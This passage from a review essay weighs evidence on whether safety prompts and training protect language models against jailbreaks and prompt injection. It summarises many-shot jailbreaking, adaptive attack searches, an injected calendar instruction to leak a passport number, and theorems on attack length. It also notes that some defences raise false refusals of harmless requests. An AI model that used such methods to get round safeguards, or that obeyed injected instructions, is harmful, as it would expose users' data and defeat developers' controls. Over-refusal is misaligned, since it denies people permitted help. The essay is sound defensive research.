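Adding examples to task prompts reduces safety whichever models are included. With a task prompt and ordinary examples, Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama 2 were less safe than with no prompt at all. The benefit to role prompts is much less certain, and the paper's advice to combine them with examples "for maximum safety" goes beyond the evidence. However, role prompts had already brought most models above 94%, which left little room to improve. On Pangu, ordinary examples cut harmful answers from 5.1% to 0.8%, a useful improvement.

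The content of the examples made surprisingly little difference on average. Excluding the reasoning model, refusals and ordinary exchanges weakened the task prompt almost equally, though individual models reacted very differently. This is consistent with the earlier results for refusals, because every condition with examples also included a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The study didn't test examples alone, so it can't show how a few-shot prompt compares with none.

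It also disagrees with *SG-Bench*. With a role prompt on Llama 2 7B, Mou and colleagues found that ordinary examples raised harmful answers from 4.0% to 10.6%, while Wang and colleagues found no change on the same requests. Mou's team added its jailbreak-test examples only to role prompts, so Wang's team can't be right to suggest that the earlier warning about examples really applies to task prompts. The two teams used different examples, prompt wordings and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement.

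### Role reinforcement and diluted attention

Wang and colleagues explain their pattern with two mechanisms. Examples of good behaviour are supposed to strengthen the identity that a role prompt sets up, by the same Bayesian updating as in the log-odds account. With a task prompt, the examples are supposed to draw the model's attention away from the instruction. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. They sum to one, so adding text usually leaves less for the instruction. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples L_F, the paper puts the instruction's share at roughly

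L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

The experiment measured only how often the answers were safe or were refusals, not attention. The paper describes its theorems as validated, but its limitations section describes the explanations as hypotheses. Wang and colleagues say that a role prompt is protected by its place at the start, but a task prompt also starts there, before the examples, and is about the same length, so the formula should apply equally to both.

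They also argue that refusals damage task prompts more than ordinary exchanges do because refusals are longer. But in the samples they print, the refusal exchange is slightly shorter than the ordinary one (22 words against 25). The extra damage also disappears when the reasoning model is excluded. They always used three examples, so they couldn't check whether more examples dilute the instruction further.

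Mou and colleagues examined attention in a few samples and saw it move from the harmful request to the surrounding text when they added a jailbreak. This makes a shift of attention plausible, but they tested an attacker's text, not a developer's examples. Replacing the three examples with neutral text of the same length that isn't a conversation could separate the effect of length from that of content. If the task prompt weakens just as much, length is probably the cause; otherwise, the model is learning something from the examples themselves.

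## Does the protection survive an attacker who adapts?

Even well-chosen examples sit in the same text as the attacker's words, because a plain language model has no separate channel for the developer. A goading message can therefore change what kind of assistant the model predicts next, just as the developer's polite conversations did. An attacker who sees the answers can keep adding or changing text until the defence fails, so in principle any prompt is easy to overcome. That doesn't settle whether a model with a prompt takes longer to break than one without, which several of the best-known studies didn't set out to test.

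### The attacker's term in the odds

The log-odds formula for the speaker account had one term for the starting odds and one for the developer's examples. If the attacker's text consists of passages a₁ to aₘ, it gains a third:

log[ P(S | e, a) / P(U | e, a) ] = log[ P(S) / P(U) ] + Σᵢ log[ P(eᵢ | S) / P(eᵢ | U) ] + Σⱼ log[ P(aⱼ | S) / P(aⱼ | U) ]

Here P(aⱼ | S) is the probability that such a passage appears in a conversation with a safe speaker. Goading is more common in conversations where the other party is provoked by it, so the term for goading is negative.

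Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe and an unsafe speaker start out equally likely, and that each of fourteen examples multiplies the odds of a safe speaker by 1.5. The odds reach 1.5¹⁴, or about 292 to 1. If each of the attacker's passages divides the odds by 3, six passages divide them by 729, to about 0.4 to 1, and the unsafe speaker is now more likely.

| Attacker's passages | Chance of a safe speaker, one example | Chance of a safe speaker, fourteen examples |
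|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 99% |
| 3 | 5% | 92% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 29% |

This attacker needs about five more passages to overcome the thirteen extra examples. Doubling the prompt to 28 examples would raise the odds to about 85,000 to 1, but eleven passages would reverse those odds too, so a longer prompt only stops attackers who aren't willing to write more.

But when two models face the same attack, the attacker's term is the same for both and cancels out. With these numbers, the odds with fourteen examples are 195 times the odds with one, whatever the attacker writes. An advantage of that size would have been obvious in the 2022 experiment, so the shared context can't explain the 2022 result by itself. Either the later conversations added almost nothing to the first, or the attacks worked in a way that the formula leaves out.

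The formula leaves out a good deal. An attacker may not need to change the speaker, because a harmful request can be disguised so that even a decent assistant would accept it. The attack then works even though the attacker's term is close to zero, and fourteen polite conversations would not help the model recognise the disguise. The formula also ignores the order of the examples, although Dai and Patel found that harmful examples had more effect when they came last.

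Another simplification is that every example has the same weight. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found diminishing returns instead. They attacked safety-trained models with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another. On Claude 2.0, five such examples had no effect on the tasks tested, while 256 worked consistently. With n examples, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer was roughly

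C · n^(−r) + K

where C, r and K depend on the task and the model. If r were 0.5, going from 5 examples to 20 would halve the part above K, and halving it again would take 80. The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia questions, so a developer's examples probably have diminishing returns as well. This hurts the developer more than the attacker. A developer has to process the prompt with every message, whereas an attacker can send one very long message.

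Anil and colleagues also found that larger models tended to learn faster from the harmful examples. Askell and colleagues had reported that the HHH prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models. If both results come from a general ability to learn from context, a larger model may learn more from both the developer's prompt and the attacker's.

### A proof that a long enough attack exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned much the same picture into a theorem. They write a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋, with weight α, and a well-behaved one P₊:

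P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

After the model has read a text s, the weight of the bad component becomes

1 / ( 1 + [(1 − α)/α] · [P₊(s)/P₋(s)] )

which is the odds formula in another form. A text that is much likelier under P₋ than under P₊ gives the bad component most of the weight, however small α was.

The theorem assumes a score for every sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to 1 for very good. It then needs three conditions:

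- The bad component has some weight, so α is above zero.
- The bad component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever text comes before it.
- In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, for any small ε there is a text of

(1/β) · [ log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ]

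sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad component much rarer helps surprisingly little. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 for one behaviour, by comparing the safety-trained Llama 2 13B with a copy they had trained to behave badly. At that value, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds a third of a sentence to the attack.

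A second theorem covers a developer's prompt of |s₀| sentences drawn from the good component. It also assumes that each sentence of the prompt favours P₊ by less than some limit β′, that the evidence per sentence doesn't vary too much (its variance is below σ²), and that the bad component is always likelier to produce a bad sentence. With probability 1 − δ, it is then enough for the attacker to add

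(β′/β) · |s₀| + (σ/β) · √(|s₀|/δ) + 1

sentences. In the same Llama experiment, β′/β was about 1.5 and σ/β about 0.35. For a ten-sentence prompt and δ = 0.1, the attacker would need at most 15 + 3.5 + 1, or about 20 more sentences.

Both of Wolf and colleagues' theorems give an attack length that is sufficient, but a much shorter attack may work, as their discussion of limitations acknowledges. The proof therefore doesn't support their claim that the length of the attack "must be linear" in the length of the prompt, which they present as a benefit of such prompts. When they tested an aligning prompt on Llama 2 13B, it delayed bad behaviour by only about one sentence. The theorem shows that the developer can't stop the attacker by writing a longer prompt, but it doesn't show that the prompt makes the attack any harder.

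The mixture assumption is easy to meet, because training text comes from many sources and any set of sources can be split into two groups. The conditions on the components are much harder to meet. A real model may have no component that stays bad whatever it reads, and each sentence may add less evidence as the text grows, as the diminishing returns in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* suggest it could. The theorem has a version for evidence that shrinks slowly, but not for evidence that runs out. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, not a whole useful answer, and the attack has to fit into the model's context. Attackers can't draw text directly from the bad component, but in the experiment, text from the badly behaved copy made the model behave badly within a few sentences.

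The theory also fits poorly with the results of human attacks in 2022. For a filter that picks the best of n answers, another of the theorems adds only log(n)/β sentences to the sufficient length. With sixteen answers and β at 20, that is about a seventh of a sentence, far less than the theorem allows for a long prompt. Yet in Anthropic's experiment the best-of-sixteen filter made models hardest to attack, while the prompt made no discernible difference. The theory and the experiment don't contradict each other, since a bound on the worst possible attack needn't describe what a crowdworker types, but the mismatch is a reason not to use the theorem to rank defences.

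In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of the text. Wolf and colleagues show that this can help the defence, because each good reply is more evidence for the good component. The attacker may therefore have to write more in total than in a single message. But once the model has behaved badly, its bad replies become evidence for the bad component, which helps the attacker.

### A trained attacker against prompted Gopher

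In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a prompted model against an attacker that learned from the model's answers. The target was the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with its dialogue prompt of instructions and examples. A second copy of Gopher wrote the opening questions, and a classifier decided whether each reply was offensive.

Without any tuning, the second copy wrote half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for questions that drew such replies, and the rate rose to over 40%. The attacker had found a weakness and kept using it, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. A version with a stronger penalty for straying from ordinary questions wrote questions about as varied and as successful as those paid human adversaries had written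 for an earlier study.

A developer who tested the chatbot with only the untuned questions would have underestimated its failure rate against this attacker by more than a factor of ten. Some of the increase may be spurious, because the same classifier supplied the reward and the final score, so the attacker could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. But this is unlikely to account for most of a tenfold rise.

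The experiment can't show whether the prompt helped, because Perez and colleagues did not attack Gopher without it. Without the prompt, the rate might have been twice as high, or the same. A fair control would need a second attacker, trained from scratch against Gopher given a single neutral example conversation. The first attacker's questions were tuned to the prompted model, so reusing them would probably make the control model look safer than it is.

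Perez and colleagues also generated whole conversations and found that offensive replies tended to lead to more offensive replies. The odds formula predicts this if the model treats its own words as evidence about the speaker. The finding also means a prompt's protection may not recover after the first failure, and Perez and colleagues recommend ending an offensive conversation as early as possible.

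### Prompt defences that fell from 1% to above 95%

The bleakest results come from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which reports breaking twelve published defences. Three were prompts, but none was a few-shot prompt. One was spotlighting, which Bayoumi and colleagues also tested. Another, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model still follows it. The third, RPO, adds protective text that a program has optimised against known attacks.

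Spotlighting and sandwiching are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test for models that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. An automated search that revised its attacks according to the model's responses succeeded more than 95% of the time. RPO is meant to stop jailbreaks, and two adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96% and 98% of the time on HarmBench. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, over 500 human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

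These figures are often enough for a security engineer who wants to know whether a determined attacker will get through. The researchers say that this was their question and that they did not aim to study "how hard it is to break any particular defense". To find out whether a prompt makes a model *harder* to attack, we need to compare these figures with results from the same attack on the same model without the prompt. The appendix has those results for the two injection defences.

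| Attack success rate | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fixed attack | 35% | 28% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive search | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, fixed attack | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, adaptive search | 96% | 99% | 99% |
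| GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | 75% | 47% | 69% |

Most of the near-perfect protection that disappeared had never come from the prompts. The 1% success rate was for spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama whose developers trained it to resist injections. Even without a defensive prompt, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini, spotlighting reduced the same attack's success rate from 30% to 28%.

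The prompts don't seem to have slowed the attacker down on most models, though they could have done so without changing success rates this close to 100%. The median number of queries before the first success on Gemini was 13 without a defence and 14 with either prompt. On Meta SecAlign it was 37 in all three cases, and on Llama it rose only from 14 to 17 with sandwiching.

GPT-5 Mini is the exception. Spotlighting cut the adaptive success rate from 75% to 47%, and successful searches took a median of about 74 queries instead of 58. With 80 scenarios, the 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly 15 points, so the 28-point drop is probably real. The researchers expect that a budget larger than their 800 queries would break GPT-5 Mini as well. They may be right, but the defence would still have slowed the attacker down. Their summary that such prompts add no robustness fits the other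 three models better than this one.

The human competition also had undefended controls. Its success rates are shares of all submissions. The rate was higher with spotlighting than without it in four of six model settings and lower in the other two. It rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. For sandwiching, the average rate over six settings was 4.8% without the defence and 5.0% with it.

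The results that suggest spotlighting helped attackers probably reflect who took part and what they were paid for. Prizes went to the shortest successful attack, so someone with a working attack might submit many shortened versions, and each would count as another success. Even so, the average result is similar to the one from 2022.

### Examples and warnings on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, contains the most direct test among these studies of example conversations against an adaptive attacker. It describes attacks on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a safety-trained model. The user asks for a summary of a calendar event, and the event contains hidden instructions to pass on the user's passport number, which appeared earlier in the conversation. Each attack text had to work on 500 conversations that the attacker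 had not seen.

One defence described such attacks to the model and showed it examples before it read the calendar event. Another, the warning, came after the event and told the model not to reveal private information. In the static test, the researchers optimised the attack texts against undefended Gemini and then tried them on the defended model. In the adaptive test, they optimised the texts against the defended model. The three attack programs were Beam Search, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, and Actor Critic and TAP, which rewrite the attack in ordinary language.

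| Attack success rate | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Examples, static | 34.4% | 46.2% | 67.6% |
| Examples, adaptive | 66.6% | 59.8% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting, static | 13.0% | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Spotlighting, adaptive | 64.8% | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Warning, static | 0.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Warning, adaptive | 0.0% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

The examples looked moderately useful in the static test, but once TAP could adapt, they stopped fewer than one attack in fifty. They still cut the success rates of Beam Search and Actor Critic by over 30 percentage points, even after those programs adapted. Whether the examples seem to give partial protection or none therefore depends on which programs are tested. An attacker can pick the best program, so TAP's figure is the relevant one for a capable attacker, while the other two apply to weaker ones.

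The query counts don't show that the examples made the searches longer. TAP needed 4,320 queries to find its best text against the undefended model and 1,620 against the model with examples. Actor Critic also needed fewer with the examples, while Beam Search went from about 125,000 to 175,000. These counts are a poor measure of effort, because each comes from a single search in which luck plays a large part, and each covers the queries up to the best text rather than the first success. The sums involved are small in any case. Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful attack text against undefended Gemini cost less than $10 to make.

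Across eight defences and three search programs, adaptive attacks did at least as well as static ones in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight, the static attacks, which reuse texts found against the undefended model, worked better, perhaps because a defended model gives the search program less useful feedback. A low success rate for adaptive attacks can therefore mean that the search failed to find attacks that would work, so the higher of the two rates is the safer estimate of how vulnerable the model is.

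### Where the examples stand

The warning did far better than the examples. Shi and colleagues think this is largely because the warning comes after the attacker's text and the examples come before it. They had tested position separately on an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with static Actor Critic attacks hidden in an email.

| Defensive text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.4% |
| Description of the attack, at the start | 98.2% |
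| Description, one example of giving in and one of resisting, at the start | 89.6% |
| Description, four examples of each, at the start | 91.6% |
| Description, after the email | 63.4% |
| Description and one example of resisting, after the email | 19.8% |

Eight examples worked no better than two when placed at the start of the prompt, but a single example of resisting, placed after the email, cut the attack's success rate from 63.4% to 19.8%. This supports Wei and colleagues, who had suggested putting refusals after the conversation but hadn't tested the idea. It also suggests that the HHH prompt, like nearly every few-shot prompt, had its examples in the less effective position, at the start.

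When the examples came late, the quality score for summaries of ordinary emails fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and then 0.12 as protection improved, so the defence may have worked partly by making the model worse at using any email. Quality hardly changed when the examples came at the start. Shi and colleagues did not test late examples against an attack that had adapted to them.

Early examples protected the stronger model more. They cut Actor Critic's static success rate from 98.2% to 14.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 97.6% to 89% on Flash. We shouldn't expect the same under adaptive attack, given what happened to the static results on Gemini 2.0.

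Position can't fully explain the warning's success, because sandwiching also puts the developer's text last, and adaptive attacks still defeated it on most models. The difference may be in the content. Sandwiching repeats the task, so an attack can avoid conflicting with it by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in that task, whereas the warning forbids the harmful action itself. That also makes the warning a narrow defence, since it would hinder a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues say that the warning probably fits their simple test too closely and may do worse against more complex attacks.

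### Twenty refusals against two hundred bad examples

Anil and colleagues tested example refusals and a written warning as defences against an attack that is itself made of examples. On Claude 2.0, an attack with 205 examples of harmful compliance succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Putting 20 example refusals before the attack lowered the success rate to 54%. A written warning before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

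On its own, the refusals' reduction from 61% to 54% could be chance, because with at most 256 test questions the 95% margin for the difference is at least 8 points. But a small reduction appeared at every attack length, which makes a weak but real effect more likely.

This may be partly because the attacker had ten examples for each of the developer's. If each refusal cancelled one harmful example, 185 of the 205 would remain, and with diminishing returns those would be nearly as effective. However, the refusals also helped only a little against the shortest attacks, where they outnumbered the attacker's eight examples. Those attacks seldom worked anyway, so there was less to gain, but the order probably mattered as well, since the attack came between the refusals and the question. Anil and colleagues add that a developer could try to match longer attacks with more refusals, but that a defence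 which has to grow with the attack is impractical.

The 2% was measured against a fixed attack, so nobody should expect it to hold against an attacker who knows about the warning and writes around it. The comparison between the two defences is still informative because both faced the same attack. Like the Gemini results, it suggests that a model that has learned to follow instructions resists better when told what not to do than when shown examples. A plain model has not learned to follow instructions, so examples may work better there, but none of these studies compared the two defences on a plain model.

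### Why the results differ

Researchers call attackers with very different resources "adaptive". The crowdworkers of 2022 had a few turns, and Mistral-7B had ten attempts when Bayoumi and colleagues found that a self-reminder kept part of its advantage. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had up to 800 queries, and TAP used thousands. In some of its attacks on other prompts and defences, the attacking model also received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence. Because these budgets differ so much, a prompt that looks useful in one test can look useless in another.

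Needing a large budget is also less of an obstacle when an attacker can reuse the result. The texts used against Gemini worked on unseen conversations, so an attacker could run one search and send its result to any number of users.

In a prompt injection, the user is innocent and the attacker's text arrives in an email or a web page, so the developer can tell the model which text to distrust. This is the idea behind spotlighting. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so there is no trusted request to return to, and sandwiching would only repeat the harmful one. A few-shot prompt of polite conversations is a defence against jailbreaks, so the detailed comparisons on AgentDojo and Gemini, which concern prompt injection, apply to it only indirectly. *The Attacker Moves Second* tests one prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, RPO, but doesn't report how often the same attacks succeed without it.

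## Does the prompt matter less than the model's training?

Anthropic's plain models of 2022 were never trained to refuse anything, so the HHH prompt had no trained refusals to trigger. One view is that prompts work better on safety-trained models, because a prompt can trigger refusals the model has already learned. The other is that training accounts for nearly all of a model's resistance to red-teaming and the prompt adds little. If the first view is right, the 2022 result is weak evidence about how well prompts work on today's chatbots.

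### Sparrow and the prompted model before it

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) compared a prompted chatbot with one trained with human feedback. Participants tried to trick the trained chatbot, Sparrow, into breaking rules against things like threats, insults and pretending to be a person, and succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model, which relied on a prompt, broke the rules roughly three times as often.

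The two models differed in more than training, because Sparrow could also search the web and support its answers with evidence. DeepMind had used people's attempts to trick Sparrow to train a second model that recognises broken rules, so Sparrow's training covered the rules on which it was tested. Without a success rate for an unprompted model, the comparison shows what training added to a prompted model but not what the prompt contributed. Sparrow may also have retained some of the prompt, since it introduces itself in DeepMind's sample conversation as "respectful, polite and inclusive", words from Gopher's dialogue prompt.

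Still, people found the trained model much harder to trick. In Anthropic's experiment, rejection sampling and (on one measure) RLHF also helped, while the prompt did not. This suggests that training mattered more than the prompt for the models of 2022.

### One instruction, different amounts of training

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that on two of three tests, a prompt mattered more the more a model was trained. If training simply replaced prompts, it should have mattered less. They took assistants of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, saved copies after 50 to 1,000 steps of RLHF, and asked each for unbiased answers.

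In one test, models answer questions that invite a stereotype. For example, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. Without an instruction, the bias score stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters and then rose to about 0.20, on a scale where 1 means every definite answer followed a stereotype. At 175 billion parameters, a one-sentence request to avoid stereotypes cut the score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also reasoned about how to comply. More RLHF lowered the score in every condition, most of all with the request alone.

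Training changed a prompt's effect most clearly in a test about admitting students to a law class. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one, and asking it to ignore race made almost no difference. After 1,000 steps, the same request made it about 10 points *more* likely to admit the Black student. So training gave the instruction a strong effect, but the model still did not ignore race. On the third test, about pronouns, 50 steps were enough for the prompt to have an effect, and further training had no clear effect.

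None of these models was plain, since even the least trained had been through 50 training steps. Nobody was attacking them, either. Later work also disputes parts of the account. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) rejects the 22-billion threshold, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are poor at recognising moral problems and at using feedback about them.

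A model that gets better at following directions may also get better at following an attacker's, and this is the bigger difficulty for defence. Ganguli and colleagues could steer the largest model towards gender-neutral pronouns, or towards pronouns that matched the actual share of women in each occupation, just by asking. They warn that the same technique could produce unethical output. Developers have responded by training the effect of a safety prompt into the weights and by teaching models whose directions to prioritise.

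### A safety prompt in Llama 2's weights

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used a form of context distillation for its chat model. The developers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a request meant to provoke a harmful answer, which usually made the model's answer safer. They then trained the model to give that answer to the same request without the sentence.

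Anthropic distilled its prompt on general text. Meta later distilled its own on attempts to provoke the model, which should better preserve the prompt's effect in hostile conversations. Meta's prompt is also an instruction rather than a set of examples.

Meta measured the effect only with a safety reward model, a preference model that scores how safe an answer is. A general safety sentence in the prompt raised the scores, and a prompt with an answer plan for the type of risk raised them further. Answers that started with low scores improved a lot, but good answers could get worse because the model focused too much on the prompt and gave vague warnings. Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if it scored higher than the original, so some of the final improvement is a result of this selection. Meta reports no attack success rates with and without distillation.

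More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, and Meta retrained the models on what they found. Testers at first found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour against the 7B model, and after several rounds they found 0.45. This is good evidence that training can make a model harder to break for attackers who adapt. But the figures measure the effect of all the training together, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the distilled prompt.

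Meta kept using a safety prompt after training Llama 2's chat models, which suggests that training had not captured everything the prompt could offer. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that Meta ran its published evaluations with a safety prompt and later released it as the default, and that experiments found the chat model safer with the prompt than without it. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a role prompt made the 7B chat model safer against fixed attacks. Some figures usually credited to Llama 2's training, such as the fall in toxic output from 24.6% for the plain 70B model to 0.01% for the chat version, may therefore reflect both training and a prompt.

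### Teaching a model whose text comes first

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritise instructions in the system message over those from the user, and the user's over those in web pages and other outside material.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of example. For examples where the instructions agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For examples where the instructions conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. For instance, a model told to translate a text that contains a command should translate the command rather than follow it. If it cannot proceed, it should refuse.

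Robustness was up to 63% higher on the main tests than for a model that had the same training without these examples, and up to 34% higher on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. But the model trained with the examples also refused more harmless requests written to look like attacks.

In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues make a rare comparison of prompting with training. They wrote the ranking into a system message and gave that message to a model that had not been trained to follow the ranking. This worked far less well than training. Giving the message to the trained model sometimes worked best. That fits the view that a prompt's effect depends on training, although the training clearly contributed more than the message.

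The jailbreak result is hard to interpret because the researchers placed the jailbreaks in the system message. A model that had only learned to trust system text should have become easier to jailbreak, so the training must have taught something broader, perhaps a general suspicion of attempts to change the rules. A ranking would also do little for a prompt like Anthropic's from 2021. Its fourteen conversations contain no rule against harmful answers, so a harmful request doesn't contradict anything in them.

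### How reliably current models keep to system text

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system text, the model followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. Among the twelve configurations reported in detail, the rate ranged from 98.3% for GPT 5.4 to 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. They also tried a firmer version of each rule, which told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

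| Rule kept against a direct request | Rule stated simply | Firmer wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% |

Firmer wording removed more than two thirds of the failures on average, so the prompt's wording still matters for trained models. It made the least difference where the model was already reliable. On Qwen, it more than doubled compliance, but the model still failed to follow the rule nearly three times in ten.

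The rules mostly cover format, topics, private information and tool use. Each test has a single user message, so the user can't make a second attempt. Not every failure is due to a conflicting request, because models followed the system text only 96.6% of the time even when the user's request didn't conflict with it.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorts eight models into those that favour the system text, those that favour the user and those for which an instruction's position has no effect. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. Yet in tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, a self-reminder removed two thirds of an adaptive attacker's successes on the same model.

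*How Language Models Choose Sides* tests conflicts over formatting and style, which may explain the difference. A reminder to be responsible may work by making a trained refusal more likely, without the model giving the developer's text any special authority. A formatting rule has no trained refusal to trigger. But Bayoumi and colleagues also put their reminder after the user's message, where defensive text tends to work better, so its position could explain the difference instead.

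Training could also accidentally teach a model to rank the user's instructions above the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers. On a set of simple conflicts between the system prompt and the user, most did worse than guessing because they preferred answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt's rule. A developer who used such a judge to supply rewards could train a model to ignore its system prompt.

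### More cautious, or better at spotting harm?

Some of a prompt's protection may come from making the model readier to refuse everything, as the false refusals on Llama suggested, and not from helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two effects using signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

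d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

One study tested 13 trained models on a fixed set of requests, using eight types of written system prompt. The choice of model accounted for most of the variation in d′ (sensitivity), with a partial eta squared of 0.914 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.080 for the type of prompt. The type of prompt had more influence on c (response bias) than on d′, with a partial eta squared of 0.286. All 13 models were readier to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing (average c of 0.302) than when it stressed answering (0.553).

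At a fixed d′ of 2.37, about the average in the study, switching from the answering prompt to the refusing one raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and false refusals from about 4% to 7%. The model refuses more often, but its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, which d′ measures, does not change.

This is decent evidence that training matters more than the prompt, though weaker than one might infer from the figure of 0.914. The models differed in size and design as well as in safety training, and prompts would have accounted for more of the variation among thirteen similar models. The three most advanced models also answered only 28 to 30 requests each. Some prompts are probably exceptions, such as Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code, which reduced both kinds of error.

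### The comparison that is missing

An experiment could decide between the two views with four attack success rates, from the plain and the safety-trained version of one model, each with and without the same prompt. With *prompt* and *training* set to 0 or 1,

logit P(success) = β₀ + β₁ · prompt + β₂ · training + β₃ · prompt · training

If training makes prompts effective, the prompt lowers the odds of a successful attack by a larger factor on the trained model, and β₃ is clearly negative. If training alone makes the model harder to attack, β₂ is strongly negative and the two terms that include the prompt are close to zero.

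No published study seems to report an adaptive attacker's success rates against models with and without safety training, each tested with and without the prompt. Lin and colleagues and Azmat and colleagues compared prompted plain models with unprompted trained models, but didn't test trained models with the prompt. The self-reminder results from Xie and colleagues come closer, if Vicuna 13B is treated as a model without safety training. Converting their success rates into odds casts doubt on their conclusion that a reminder works only on a model that already has the right values.

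| | Odds of success, no reminder | With reminder | Reminder divides odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 6.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 0.17 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.0 | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The reminder had nearly the same effect on Vicuna as on Llama 2's chat version, which is the same size. The two models themselves differed far more, by a factor of about 40, so for this pair training mattered more than the prompt. The reminder had larger effects on OpenAI's models, which could mean that better training makes a reminder more effective, but those models differ from the other two in too many ways to tell. The tests also used a fixed set of jailbreaks, and Vicuna is not really a plain model, because it had been trained to hold conversations.

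Even plain models differ from one another. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared two models before any instruction training, one of which had been pretrained with safety in mind. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time on the standard model and 11% on the other. Web text from after 2022 presumably also contains many examples of chatbots refusing requests, which Anthropic's early models can't have been trained on. A few-shot prompt might therefore protect a plain model better today than it did in 2022, even if nobody has trained that model to refuse.

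*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) reports that adding only 500 to 1,000 safety examples to about 20,000 ordinary training examples substantially reduced harmful answers. An experimenter could add such examples in stages and test the same few-shot prompt at each stage to see when, if ever, it becomes an effective defence against human red-teamers.

*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closest to the missing comparison for adaptive attackers. It tests two 70B Llama models, one of which has extra training against prompt injection. Both are safety-trained, and the prompt defence is spotlighting rather than few-shot prompting. The extra training helped far more than spotlighting against fixed attacks, but neither gave any real protection against adaptive ones.
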